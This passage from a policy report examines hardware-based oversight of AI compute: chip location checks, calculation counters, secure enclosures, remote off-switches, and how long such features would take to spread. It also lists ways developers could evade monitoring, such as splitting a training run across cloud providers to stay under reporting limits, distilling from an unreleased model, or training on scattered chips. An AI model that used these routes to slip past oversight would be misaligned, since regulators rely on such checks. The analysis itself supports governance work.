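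| Further time until it is 10% of the world total | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |

With faster growth, chips without the features would fall to a tenth of the total four and a half years from now, instead of nearly eight. But their combined computing power would be almost three times as large. A government worried about a hidden stockpile may therefore prefer slow growth until the features are ready and fast growth afterwards.

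Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the features to all leading chip designs would take one to four years. They use Epoch AI's data to estimate that the older chips would stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones go on sale. Together, the two steps would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if growth in computing power slowed.

### Which oversight features are ready?

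*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 study, rates 20 ways to oversee AI through hardware. Some have two ratings because a basic version will be ready before a secure one.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, on-site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term, with engineering work | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
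| Needs research and development | Counters that record a chip's calculations, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The H100 already has security hardware that could send the reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could ask exporters or users to run the check periodically, and cites an estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The basic version needs only software, so shortages of memory or packaging would not delay it.

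Counting a chip's calculations is harder. In one design, thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. According to the study, circuits this small would probably have too little room for protection against physical attacks.

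*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. This processor could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing details of the model. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but expect strong physical security to take several years. The processor also could not judge a user's intentions, such as whether someone searching for software flaws planned to fix them or exploit them.

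The study's main finding is that treaties between rival governments most need the features that are furthest from ready, such as calculation counters and proof of training, because rivals are unlikely to trust each other's cloud companies to report honestly. But the study also rates inspections, power monitoring and chip registries as well suited to a treaty. Inspectors could start work now, and power monitoring can already detect large data centres, though it can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. The ratings are one author's judgement based on published research, so secret work by governments or chipmakers may be further along.

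### Is the window closing?

The study argues that governments have limited time to require such features, because they can do so easily only while a few companies make advanced chips. It cites estimates that the features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, they would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. In the study's pessimistic scenario, the time for requiring them easily runs out in about 2032, and in its optimistic scenario, in about 2036. These last two dates are only a rough guide, because they are not based on forecasts of market share.

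The four-year estimate for the features to spread depends on how fast supply grows. After four years, chips without them would make up about 3 percent of computing power if supply grew 2.5-fold a year, but about 20 percent if it grew 1.5-fold a year.

The study's argument about concentration mainly concerns logic factories, which belong to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The outlook for packaging and memory is different.

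Packaging is already spreading to more firms. This makes finished chips harder to count, but it would not stop governments from requiring calculation counters. Chip designers would add the counters to the logic die, and Akimitsu estimates that one firm supplies about 86 percent of AI chips. But more packaging firms would give attackers more places to tamper with chips. The study warns that someone who compromised a packaging plant could put a hidden flaw into a whole production run.

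Memory production is likely to stay concentrated for longer than packaging. The shortage has not led to a fourth large HBM maker outside China, so governments could probably still estimate chip production there from memory shipments even after packaging becomes less concentrated. In China, this method could stop working before 2032 if CXMT reaches the HBM capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for the end of 2028 and achieves good yields.

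Barnett calls concentration "a governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it through export controls on chipmaking machines. But that would keep chip buyers dependent on the same few firms, so future shortages could last longer. Importing countries may also object to chips that a foreign government can switch off, which would give them a reason to support new suppliers.

### When developers need fewer chips

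Even with full control of chip production, governments would struggle to oversee developers who could train dangerous models on a few chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) accepts that better algorithms and untracked or scattered chips could make computing power less useful for oversight.

Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a model of the same ability would take about 11,000 chips in two years at the low rate, or 28 at the high rate. It would take only 16 chips, or two ordinary servers, after eight years at the low rate or about two years at the high rate. Features that take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread would therefore be useful for this purpose only if the true rate is near the low end.

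Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. At the low rate of algorithmic progress, the same stockpile could train three times as many models of a given ability each year as it could the year before. But old chips become less useful for training the most advanced models, because the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Replacing old chips therefore does more to help a government oversee the newest models than to help it keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading.

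Developers can also avoid limits on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the limit.

It is unclear whether plentiful chips would make algorithms improve faster. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, but a shortage gives them more reason to look for efficient methods. Barnett and Scher list the effect of blocking access to chips as an open question.

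### Training on scattered chips

Developers may also be able to train a model without a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between training across several clusters and training on many volunteers' computers. Both make training harder to detect and stop. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

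A developer could also divide a large training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting limit. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the work as 58 runs of 10²² operations each.

Epoch AI notes that frontier companies still invest heavily in ever larger sites, which make it easier to train more capable models. This suggests that scattered training still has disadvantages at the frontier, although companies also build large sites to serve customers. It is weaker evidence about someone trying to avoid detection, who might accept slower training.

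Scattered training makes it less useful to monitor only large clusters, but the chips still need HBM and advanced packaging, so suppliers' records would help estimate how many chips exist. Kryś and colleagues also think export controls remain relevant. Barnett discusses limiting the memory in any cluster that governments do not monitor as one response.

Such a limit would have to be very low to stop people from running a finished model. The largest open models have about 1 terabyte of parameters, which fits in the memory of four Blackwell Ultra GPUs. If a dangerous model's parameters became public, governments would have to find machines that small, and plentiful supply would put many more of them into use.
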